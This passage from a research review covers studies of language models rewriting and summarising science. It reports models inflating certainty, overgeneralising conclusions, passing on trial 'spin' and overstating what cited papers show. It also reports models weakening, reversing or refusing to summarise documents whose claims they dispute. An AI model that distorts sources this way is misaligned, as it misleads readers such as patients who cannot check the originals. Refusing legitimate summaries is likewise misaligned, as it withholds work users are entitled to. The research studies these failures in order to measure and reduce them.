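| 6 | "reduces" to "appears to reduce" | Clearly source | Slightly source | −1 |
| 7 | "may" to "might" | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0 |
| 8 | "in patients under 40" deleted | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0 |
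| 9 | Active to passive voice | Slightly output | Slightly source | 0 |
| 10 | "may act as" to "could serve as" | No clear difference | Slightly output | 0 |

Certainty changed in six of the ten pairs, so certainty distortion is 60%. Certainty rose in four pairs (40%) and fell in two (20%), so the ratio of rises to falls is 2. The ratio is needed because certainty distortion counts rises and falls alike. A model that added unnecessary hedges to six of the ten texts would also score 60%.

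Certainty distortion also counts small and large changes equally. Only pair 1 has a clear difference, so counting only clear differences would reduce the figure from 60% to 10%. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite scientific findings as news, certainty distortion ranged from 44% to 75% across models, while the stricter count ranged from 4% to 16%.

Pair 8 is a tie because the judge is instructed to decide only which text presents its main finding more confidently. The measure would therefore not detect that the claim now covers every patient.

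### How far to trust the judge

Belem and colleagues first tested a simpler version of the judge, with three possible answers, on their edited findings. It correctly identified 99 of 100 edits that lowered certainty and 91 of 100 that raised it. It was less reliable on 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. It called 62 of them ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25 (which would also count as ties), and found a change in the other 13.

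Some of these 13 changes may be real. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of the edited pairs and agreed poorly on those meant to be equally certain (kappa 0.22, compared with about 0.74 for the others). Still, the judge alone could produce a certainty distortion of around 10%. Nine of the 13 changes were rises and four were falls, but 13 cases are too few to show that the judge is biased towards finding rises.

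The team then compared the final version of the judge with human judgements of 240 pairs. Each of the 129 participants judged 20 pairs, which gave about 11 judgements per pair. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The judge's correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 between an average participant and the consensus of the others. The judge also outperformed a classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' data by 0.16.

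The judge is therefore a better guide to the average reader than a randomly chosen reader would be. This is a weak standard because the participants agreed poorly with each other. They had also passed a screening test that required choosing the majority's answer in at least four of five examples, so other readers might agree even less. Certainty distortion is more useful for comparing large sets of rewrites than for deciding whether a particular summary is too strong.

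The judge was right in some examples and wrong in others. A radiology report stated that the outline of a heart "appears top normal in size", and a model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size". The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, while the older classifier detected no change. But the judge also reported a clear rise in certainty when "pericardial fluid would be difficult to exclude" became "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid", although both versions leave the question open.

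Reversing the order of the texts produced conflicting answers for 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the output. The judge tended to analyze the second text more thoroughly and sometimes detected hedges there that it had missed when the same text came first. When Belem and colleagues used a stronger model to resolve the conflicts, it labeled half of them ties and could not resolve another third. Counting all the conflicting pairs as ties therefore seems reasonable.

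A judge might also favour output from its own family of models. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared three GPT models using the older classifier, which is unrelated to GPT, and the ranking stayed the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that model reviewers prefer confident prose, but this should matter less here because the judge is deciding which text sounds surer, not which is better.

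### What each method catches

The next table shows how each method would handle five edits if it worked as intended. Labelling pairs directly, as Wright and Augenstein did, should give the same results as scoring claim strength, because the labels come from the same ratings.

| Edit | Comparing cues | Claim strength | Strict entailment | Checklist | Which sounds surer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may reduce" to "reduces" | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
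| "suggest" to "show" | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Age limit dropped | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| "is associated with" to "reduces" | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Uncertain |
| "reduces" to "may reduce" | Caught | Caught | Missed | Mostly missed | Caught |

No single method catches all five edits, but a strict entailment test combined with a comparison of certainty would. In practice, both would make errors, and someone would still have to read the flagged passages.

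### Finding the matching claims

All these methods depend on matching claims in the output with the corresponding claims in the source. This is easy with one-sentence texts, but a summary of a long paper may reorder, merge or omit claims. Two examples from Wright and colleagues show that similarity scores are an unreliable way to match them.

In one pair of sentences, a paper described its results on the sweetener erythritol as consistent and biologically plausible, while a news story reported how much higher erythritol levels were in young adults who later gained belly fat. The similarity score was 0.88 because the sentences shared a topic, but annotators rated the information as completely different. In the other pair, a paper and a news story both reported that men whose criminal records began in adulthood had started antisocial behaviour in childhood. Annotators gave the match 4.4 out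 of 5, but the similarity score was only 0.38 because the news sentence contained so much extra detail.

Matching a claim to its source and checking its certainty also require attention to different words. Wright and colleagues told their annotators to ignore phrases such as "The scientists show", since two sentences can report the same finding with or without them, but a certainty check has to include them. A program that used a single score for both tasks would either fail to match claims whose certainty had changed or miss the change.

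To compare whole abstracts, Belem and colleagues have a judge first list the claims that both texts contain and then compare how certainly each text states them. They found it hard to define a claim in radiology reports, so there the judge compares each sentence of the output with the original report. If a statement has no counterpart in the source, the judge marks it as not applicable, so that invented content doesn't count as a change in certainty.

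This version has had much less testing than the one for single sentences. The researchers tried the medical version on 160 rewritten sentences in which they knew the direction of the change, but they also used those sentences to improve the judge's instructions. Comparing only shared claims also misses omitted caveats. If an abstract ends with "The trial included only 40 patients" and the summary omits that sentence, every shared claim could be as certain as before, but a reader of the summary would have less reason for doubt.

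### Comparing a paper with its own evidence

All the methods above treat the source's wording as the standard, so a summary that repeats a paper's exaggerated claim will pass. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such exaggeration by comparing the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper.

One study collected 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers submitted to the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Eight language models selected the relevant text, tables and figures for each claim, then scored the claim from 0 (fully in line with the evidence) to 1 (greatly exaggerated). Each model gave one score based on the paper alone and another for each peer review it saw. Seeing a review raised the scores by 0.028 on average.

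James and colleagues trained smaller models to predict the average of these scores. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 only if the predicted and actual scores are identical. An ordinary correlation can be perfect even if every prediction is too high by the same amount. The best model, a version of Qwen3 that also used images of the tables and figures, reached 0.58, up from 0.32 before training. It reached only 0.53 when trained on text alone, so the tables and figures seem to contain useful evidence.

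A score of 0.58 means moderate agreement with other language models, not with experts. Two researchers rated only 30 claims by hand, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at an alpha of 0.62. The team included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, so the method may do worse on papers that divide experts.

In a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence from one paper fixed and varied the wording of a claim about how training changes a model's embeddings. A version that claimed to "formally prove" the effect scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A plainer version beginning "We find" scored 0.2, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The last version also described the effect as only one of several, so the hedge may not explain its lower score.

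They also used Pei and Jurgens's categories to see what overstated claims have in common. Claims with higher scores more often contained confident words about probability or extent, such as "guaranteed" and "completely", but were slightly less likely to contain confident reporting verbs, such as "show" and "demonstrate". A check for overstatement based only on the reporting verb would therefore miss much of it. The score also measures only overstatement, so it would not flag a paper that hedged a strong result too heavily.

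## Controlled tests of language models that rewrite and summarise

When a news story sounds more certain than the paper it reports, it is often impossible to tell who made the change. Tests of language models avoid this problem because the researchers choose the source text and write the instruction. They can also repeat the test with another model or instruction.

In the main tests, Belem and colleagues measured how certain a rewrite sounds, while Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how widely its conclusions apply (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*).

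### Rewriting single sentences

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings from Wright and colleagues' 2022 collection and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a pool that a classifier had rated as uncertain. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings in the role of a *New York Times* journalist and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language.

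The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which gpt-5.4-mini judged that certainty had risen or fallen, and the number of rises for every fall.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
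| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The models usually raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered it about equally often on science. On X-rays, gpt-5.4-nano raised certainty more often than it lowered it, by a wider margin than usual, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often.

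The exact percentages depend on the judge, and its errors could account for most of the lowest figure in the table, 12.5%. When Belem and colleagues used an older classifier instead, the rates dropped to 25–42% for science and 3–13% for X-rays, but certainty still rose more often than it fell in most comparisons. With that classifier, Llama 3.3 also raised certainty on X-rays more often than it lowered it, so the judge may be the reason it appeared to be an exception.

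In one rewrite, Gemini changed both a condition and a hedge. The source began "If a birth is a positive life event", which left open whether it is one. Gemini's version began "Considering birth as a positive life event", which takes that for granted. Gemini also changed the statement that the happiness response to having a child "may be strongest" the first time to "is strongest".

Part of the imbalance would arise even if a model changed certainty at random, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain. Belem and colleagues checked this by comparing the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also raised it in about 20% of findings that already sounded very certain.

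Shortening explains some of the rises in certainty, since hedges are easy to cut. But when news rewrites stayed within one word of the original length, several models still raised certainty about half the time.

The team also ran the judge on the news sentences journalists had written about the same findings. It found a change in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news rewrites. Belem and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled comparison. The journalists had not been asked to rewrite one particular sentence, and they may have had other information and aims. Their sentences also came from pairs that annotators had rated as close matches, a filter that would exclude the freest rewrites and was not applied to the models.

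Certainty changed in a smaller share of claims when the texts were longer. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 abstracts, it changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. If an abstract has five claims and each independently has a one-in-five chance of changing, about two in three abstracts will contain a change. In full X-ray findings, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. These figures are provisional because this version of the judge has had little testing.

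### Repeated rewriting, decoding and prompts

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, since people sometimes run a text through a model repeatedly. Most of the change in the scientific findings happened in the first round, but the number of X-ray sentences with raised certainty kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the number with lowered certainty hardly increased for any model. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so repeated paraphrasing had more to remove, though this may be only part of the explanation.

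Random variation in the models' wording does not fully explain the changes. A model normally picks each word partly by chance from the likely candidates. When the team used greedy decoding, which makes a model always choose the most probable word, certainty distortion on the scientific tasks increased by 9% to 20%, mostly because the models raised certainty more often. The models' most probable wording evidently expresses more certainty than the source.

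Instructions reduced the distortion somewhat. The team added three in turn, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

In the paraphrases, the share of rewrites that raised certainty fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, and the share that lowered it fell from 23.9% to 20.7%. Because these changes roughly balance, a large set of rewrites would be about as certain as its sources on average. But a person who reads one rewrite still has roughly a 40% chance of getting a version whose certainty has changed, though usually only slightly.

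### Summaries that apply more widely

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some of the models on 100 full medical articles as well. This produced 4,900 summaries. Coders classed each text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of three features, and as "restricted" otherwise:

| Feature | Restricted | Generalised |
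|---|---|---|
| No quantifier | "60% of patients benefit from drug X" | "Patients benefit from drug X" |
| Present tense | "Drug X reduced relapse" | "Drug X reduces relapse" |
| Advice | "Drug X reduced relapse" | "Doctors should prescribe drug X" |

The examples are invented. The past tense counts as restricted because it describes what happened in one study. Coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95.

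This scheme measures generality, which can increase while a text becomes more cautious. One abstract reported that aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than enoxaparin among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 reads "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". "Suggests" makes the finding sound less certain, but the summary compares the drugs in general instead of reporting what happened in one trial.

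The scheme would also miss the changes from "Drug X may reduce relapse in patients under 40" to its news version, "Drug X reduces relapse". Both would probably get the same label, because the original is already in the present tense and has no quantifier, and Peters and Chin-Yee counted hedged conclusions as generalised too.

The clearest comparison uses the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of each model's summaries had generalised conclusions. The "accuracy prompt" told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

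| Model | Plain request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee defined overgeneralisation as the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. This gives 26% for DeepSeek with a plain request (46 minus 20) and 73% for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 minus 20). These two models and ChatGPT-4o were the worst, ranging from 26% to 73% across all the prompts.

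None of the Claude models produced summaries that differed significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalised conclusions, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science. The evidence for recommending the newest Claude model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is weak. Its summaries contained twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, and the difference in the statistical model only just missed significance (p = 0.064).

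Across all the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The instruction also didn't specify what kind of inaccuracy to avoid. Belem and colleagues got a modest improvement when they explicitly mentioned certainty, though they used different models and a different measure.

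Setting the temperature to 0, which is close to greedy decoding, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding made certainty distortion worse. Both results could be right, since the first concerns tense, quantifiers and advice, the second concerns certainty, and the models were different. Together, though, they don't justify recommending a low temperature as a general remedy.

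Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models with the medical experts who summarise new articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same 100 articles, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in their summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, for example, that odds ratio would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, not almost five times as many. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but people writing publicity for a university might have generalised more.

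### Overstated trials in plain language

Medical researchers call overstating a study's results "spin", and it is common in abstracts of trials that failed to show a benefit. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how language models respond to it.

The study used 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Their wording favoured the treatment, although the trials' main results were not statistically significant. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract. One original concludes that a treatment "was at least as effective as" its comparator, while the neutral version concludes from the same trial that it "was not more effective".

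Twenty-two models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged 3.4 points higher for the versions with spin. In an earlier study, cancer experts answered the same question, and their ratings differed by only 0.7 points between versions.

The models also summarised every abstract for a ten-year-old's reading level, and three of them rated the benefit again from the summaries alone. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin, so the overstatement remained even though the vocabulary had changed completely. The study can't show whether the models made the overstatement worse, and no human readers rated the summaries. The differences were smaller (0.8 to 1.7 points) in a second test with 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions.

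The usual evaluations would miss this. *ReLay* (2026) reviews earlier research in which model-written health summaries for the public were at least as good as human ones for readability, informativeness and following guidelines, but none of these measures concerns certainty. The instructions for judging faithfulness in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow a summary sentence to omit specific details or use broader terms if it keeps the original meaning. A judge who follows them could easily accept the drug sentence without its age limit.

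### Answers that cite papers

Many people now ask a model a question and get an answer that cites research, without requesting a summary. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested how accurately such answers describe the papers they cite. The six main models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked each model whether anyone had already studied them. The models could search earlier literature but not the new papers, so the right answer was no. One question was whether a model can predict from a handful of past decisions what personal information someone will share. GPT-6 Sol began its answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open". The paper it relied on had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

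In these answers, the models described a cited paper 43 times as answering the question fully or in all but one important respect. A separate check of the papers found that 34 of these descriptions overstated how much of the question the paper answered. When Zyskind gave the models the papers and asked how much of the question each one covered, the models rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions.

The same gap appeared in the overall verdict. When forced to answer yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. For the other models, the gap was 30 to 62 percentage points.

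These answers are hard to classify by their hedges. In GPT-6 Sol's answer, the hedge "may still be open" weakens the claim that the question is new, but the rest of the sentence overstates the earlier paper. A detector that counted hedges would rate the answer as cautious.

The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice than in these figures. An answer counted as plain only if the whole answer was consistent with the question being open, and someone planning a project needs to know that a similar study exists. Language models also did all the labelling and checking, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the papers.

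### Claims that a model disputes

The tests so far mostly used claims that do not strongly conflict with what a model has learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how models summarise sources that contradict what they have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of an institutional report and had models summarise both documents in each pair. The two differed only in their central claim, which was either one that models accept, such as an established medical fact, or its opposite.

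A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at its original strength, with or without a separate disclaimer. Failures included changing "confirmed" to "alleges", adding a word such as "debunked", appending a correction, refusing, and reporting the opposite of what the document said without indicating the change.

All 22 model versions summarised claims they disputed less faithfully than claims they accepted, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with about 99% of its summaries faithful for accepted claims and 67% for disputed ones. There was almost no gap on political, historical and other questions without a settled answer.

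The overall figure includes both refusals, which are unhelpful but don't mislead readers, and reversed claims, which would make someone who read only the summary think that the document argued the opposite of what it did. On safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 47% of the documents with disputed claims and reversed the claim in only 1%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim in 47% of cases after preference training.

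Zahraei and colleagues also tested 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts. Reversals almost disappeared, and weakening became the most common failure. Some of this weakening may be harmless. Starting a summary of an anonymous post with "The post claims" attributes the claim to its source, which many editors would require. Weakening becomes misleading when a summary changes "found" to "alleges" in describing a properly conducted study. The posts had no matching versions with accepted claims, so the test can't show how much of the weakening came from the models' disagreement with the claims.

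An instruction to report the document without adding opinion made most of the fifteen models more faithful but five less so. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness on social topics fell by 26 points.

### Newer and larger models

The studies cover several generations of models:

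| Study | What it measured | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Whether spin survives | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Generality | ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek (March 2025) |
| Belem and colleagues | Certainty | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Faithfulness to disputed claims | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Zyskind | How answers describe cited papers | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |

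More capable models don't reliably do better. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o generalised more than their predecessors. In Zahraei and colleagues' test, the gap for Llama 3.1 was 7 points in the 8B version and 26 in the 70B version. Zyskind compared 22 models given the same papers and found that the gap between verdicts and ordinary answers grew with general capability (correlation 0.81), although the verdicts became more accurate.

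The results for certainty are more mixed. When models rewrote findings as news, distortion fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75% to 70% between two Gemini models. The GPT models showed no overall improvement, but the direction of the distortion changed, with GPT-5.4 lowering certainty in 31% of its news rewrites and raising it in 15%. On X-ray sentences, however, it raised certainty far more often than it lowered it.

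Zyskind's test is the only one of the five with models from the second half of 2026. It shows that the newest models still overstate research, but it didn't measure dropped hedges or generic conclusions. The percentages from the earlier tests may therefore be too high or too low for current models.

### Why models strengthen claims

One proposed cause is that models learn the habits of a genre from their training text, but this can't be the main cause, because models also raised certainty in plain paraphrases. Science journalism has a reputation for confident prose, and when Belem and colleagues asked for news, Claude and Gemini produced phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". Both distorted certainty much more often in news than in paraphrases. However, by Pei and Jurgens's measure, human science news sounds slightly less certain than the abstracts it reports, so a model that imitated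 it accurately would not raise certainty on average. Models may instead be imitating a stereotype of journalism.

Another explanation is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or a scoring program prefer. If raters like decisive answers, a model will learn to drop its hedges. Belem and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that models began to favour words of certainty after this kind of training and that the preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty. But that study tested answers to questions, where the model expresses its own confidence. Peters and Chin-Yee favour a similar explanation and note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, generalised less than most of the other new models. One model is very little evidence, and preview versions normally have preference training too.

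Zahraei and colleagues have the best experimental evidence that training matters. They tested versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. For Tulu 3 70B, the gap between accepted and disputed claims was 4 points after the model had learned from example answers and 31 points after preference training. When they rebuilt a smaller model's preference data so that faithful summaries of disputed claims counted as the better answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This experiment explains why models weaken or reverse claims they dispute, but not why "may" becomes "is" in an ordinary finding. Running Belem and colleagues' rewriting tasks on one model before and after preference training would test that more directly.

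A model might also strengthen claims it agrees with and weaken those it doubts. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported each scientific finding, and found almost no relationship between the models' answers and the changes in certainty (Kendall's tau of about −0.1). This seems to conflict with Zahraei and colleagues' results, but the two studies used very different claims. Few models will have a firm view on whether a particular diet changed gene activity in a tumour, while nearly all have learned that vaccines don't cause autism. A model's view seems to matter when a source flatly contradicts it, but hardly at all for a typical new finding.

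Compression has the most direct support as a partial cause of the added certainty, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. It can't explain why certainty also rose in rewrites that kept their length. Preference training is a plausible cause of those increases, but nobody has shown this yet.

### Should a summary keep its source's overconfidence?

Under most of these tests, a summary of a spun abstract should keep the spin, and a model that softened it without saying so would be making an error. Yun and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and regard a model that passes on spin as vulnerable to it.

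The case for correction is strongest when readers can't check the source. A patient reading a plain-language summary of a cancer trial wants to know whether the treatment works. If the summary accurately repeats the authors' optimism, the patient could make a bad decision, with no way to know that the main result was not significant.

A model that silently corrects an overstated claim hides what the source said. Its toned-down summaries would mislead a journalist looking for exaggerated papers or a doctor comparing two reviews. The correction may also be wrong, because new research sometimes contradicts accepted knowledge and turns out to be right, and models are not good at recognising when their own expectations are reliable. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), models and human experts predicted the results of recent experiments. The experts were right about 5% of the time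 on outcomes they considered hard to predict and about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. Predicting an experiment is harder than noticing an overstated conclusion, but a model that rewrites a claim because it seems unlikely relies on much the same judgement.

Zahraei and colleagues propose a compromise: report the claim as the source made it and put any disagreement in a separate note. They also limit the duty of faithfulness to requests to report what a document says. Someone who asks whether to drink bleach should get a direct warning, whatever the document claims.

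The note's quality depends on how well models recognise overstatement. In Yun and colleagues' main test, models identified spin with 67% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model reached 97%. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the effect of spin from 3.4 points to 1.1. On the second set of abstracts, average accuracy was 60%. The models tested are now old, and current ones may well do better.

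The note also has to come from a separate step. Zyskind used a fixed template to build new answers from each model's yes-or-no verdict and its checks of the cited papers. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called an open question open from 8% to 95%. When all six models worked from the same papers, the template raised the share from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their verdict raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled.

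The source often contains what the reader needs. The abstract that called a treatment "at least as effective" also gave the main result with a p-value of 0.43, which shows no significant difference. A summary can include that result without relying on the model's opinion. If a paper concludes from a trial of 40 people that "Drug X reduces relapse", a summary can report both the conclusion and the trial's size. Changing the conclusion to "Drug X may reduce relapse" would describe the evidence better but credit the authors with caution they didn't show.

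## Hedging in published papers and in the answers of AI products

In real use, scientists decide which of a model's edits to keep, and AI search products write answers from whatever web pages they find. Several teams have looked for signs of overconfidence, some in published abstracts and others in AI products' answers to the public.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

*SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares papers from four machine-learning conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 16,754 earlier papers came from ICLR 2020–2023 and NeurIPS 2021–2022. ICLR 2023 is in the earlier group because authors submitted their papers in September 2022. The 28,192 later papers came from ICLR 2024–2025, NeurIPS and ICML 2023–2025, and EMNLP 2023.

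The count covered ten hedges in the abstracts: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". Their rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Seven assertive words, such as "demonstrate", "prove" and "outperform", stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words.

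The list leaves out many hedges, such as "perhaps" and "we believe", and Pei and Jurgens's ratings showed that a hedge count is only a rough guide to how certain a text sounds. Jang and colleagues also didn't compare the abstracts with earlier drafts or with the papers' results, so the trend can't show that any particular claim is too strong. Hedging might have fallen in the same way if machine-learning results had become more solid.

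### Did AI remove the hedges?

The fall in hedging is consistent with AI-assisted writing. Its timing matches, and controlled tests show that models often drop hedges. Stock phrases also became more common in the abstracts over the same period. "Existing methods often" appeared in 10 of the earlier abstracts and 174 of the later ones, about a tenfold increase after adjusting for the larger number of papers.

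Jang and colleagues add that a change in research norms should have made hedges rarer and assertive words more common. This argument is weak because authors who came to prefer plain statements might replace "may improve accuracy" with "improves accuracy", which contains none of the ten hedges or seven assertive words.

The size of the fall is also hard to explain by AI alone. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues (2025) that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held for these conferences, and the modified abstracts originally had a typical number of hedges, the models would have had to delete practically every hedge in them to cause a fall of 22.8%. Unless AI use was heavier in machine learning, or lighter edits that the estimate doesn't count also removed hedges, something else must have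 contributed.

There are several candidates:

- **Topics.** Machine learning changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025, and some kinds of paper may need fewer hedges than others. Jang and colleagues did not control for topic.
- **Venues.** Two thirds of the earlier papers came from ICLR, compared with about a fifth of the later ones. This can't be the main explanation, because hedging fell within ICLR (by 20.7%) and within NeurIPS (by 31.1%).
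- **Fashion.** Yao and colleagues (2023) counted hedges in 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* and found that they became less common between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, compared trends because a comparison of two averages can't distinguish a sudden change from a decline that was already under way. They used the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. For each feature of the writing, they estimated the monthly trend before November 2022 and tested whether the slope changed afterwards. If hedging had been rising by 0.10 per 1,000 words each year and then rose by only 0.04, the slope would have changed by −0.06, even though hedging was still becoming more common.

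After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hedging trend shifted downwards in statistics, quantitative biology and, most strongly, artificial intelligence, but upwards in medicine. The medical result counts against the idea that AI tools are removing hedges from scientific writing in general. However, the medical preprints only go back to June 2019, so most of the period before ChatGPT fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have been an unusual time for medical writing.

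Hubarava and Ineichen also tried earlier dates as a check. They often found changes at these dates too, because the language was already drifting, but the change was largest at November 2022 in 19 of 20 representative comparisons across different features. The changes they found weren't confined to one fast-growing topic in each field. They do not attribute the changes to AI, since machine translation, editorial practices and fashion could all have contributed.

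*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) comes closer to linking the fall in hedging directly to AI. It separates abstracts that AI had probably influenced from the rest, and hedging fell mainly in the first group. The smaller fall in the rest may come from AI use that the classification missed. But engineers who use AI may have written differently in the first place. Comparing each author's abstracts before and after they started using AI would help to rule this out.

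### When an abstract is surer than its paper

Even a faithful summary of an abstract can overstate the paper's findings. Thelwall (2026) studied this problem in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* because paywalls and copyright often keep AI systems from reading full papers. He had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read articles from eight journals and rate how strongly each stated its main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). The model gave all three ratings to 14,149 articles.

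In six of the journals, claims were weakest on average in the discussion. They were strongest in the abstract in some journals, such as *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and in the conclusions in others. The ratings differed little between sections in the humanities and social science journals.

The model also labeled whether each article used hedges and boosters when discussing its results. In most of the journals, nearly all articles contained hedges. Hedges were less common in *Electronics* and in the mathematics journal *Fractal and Fractional*, and boosters tended to be more common where hedges were rarer. Claims were strongest in the more formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Thelwall suggests that mathematical results may need less hedging, so a low hedge count may not indicate overconfidence.

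A system that reads only the abstract of a medical paper may miss the more cautious version of the claim in the discussion. Its answer could match the abstract exactly and still express more certainty than the paper as a whole.

Thelwall did not test any AI answers, so this remains an inference. The model that rated the abstracts had also been given the rest of each article, and its ratings may reflect an expectation that discussions are cautious. Thelwall did not compare its ratings with people's because he wanted to know how a language model would interpret the text. But the ratings come from only one model, and another model's ratings might differ less between the sections.

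### Search answers checked against their sources

A confident answer may simply be repeating a confident web page, so an audit has to compare the two to show strengthening.

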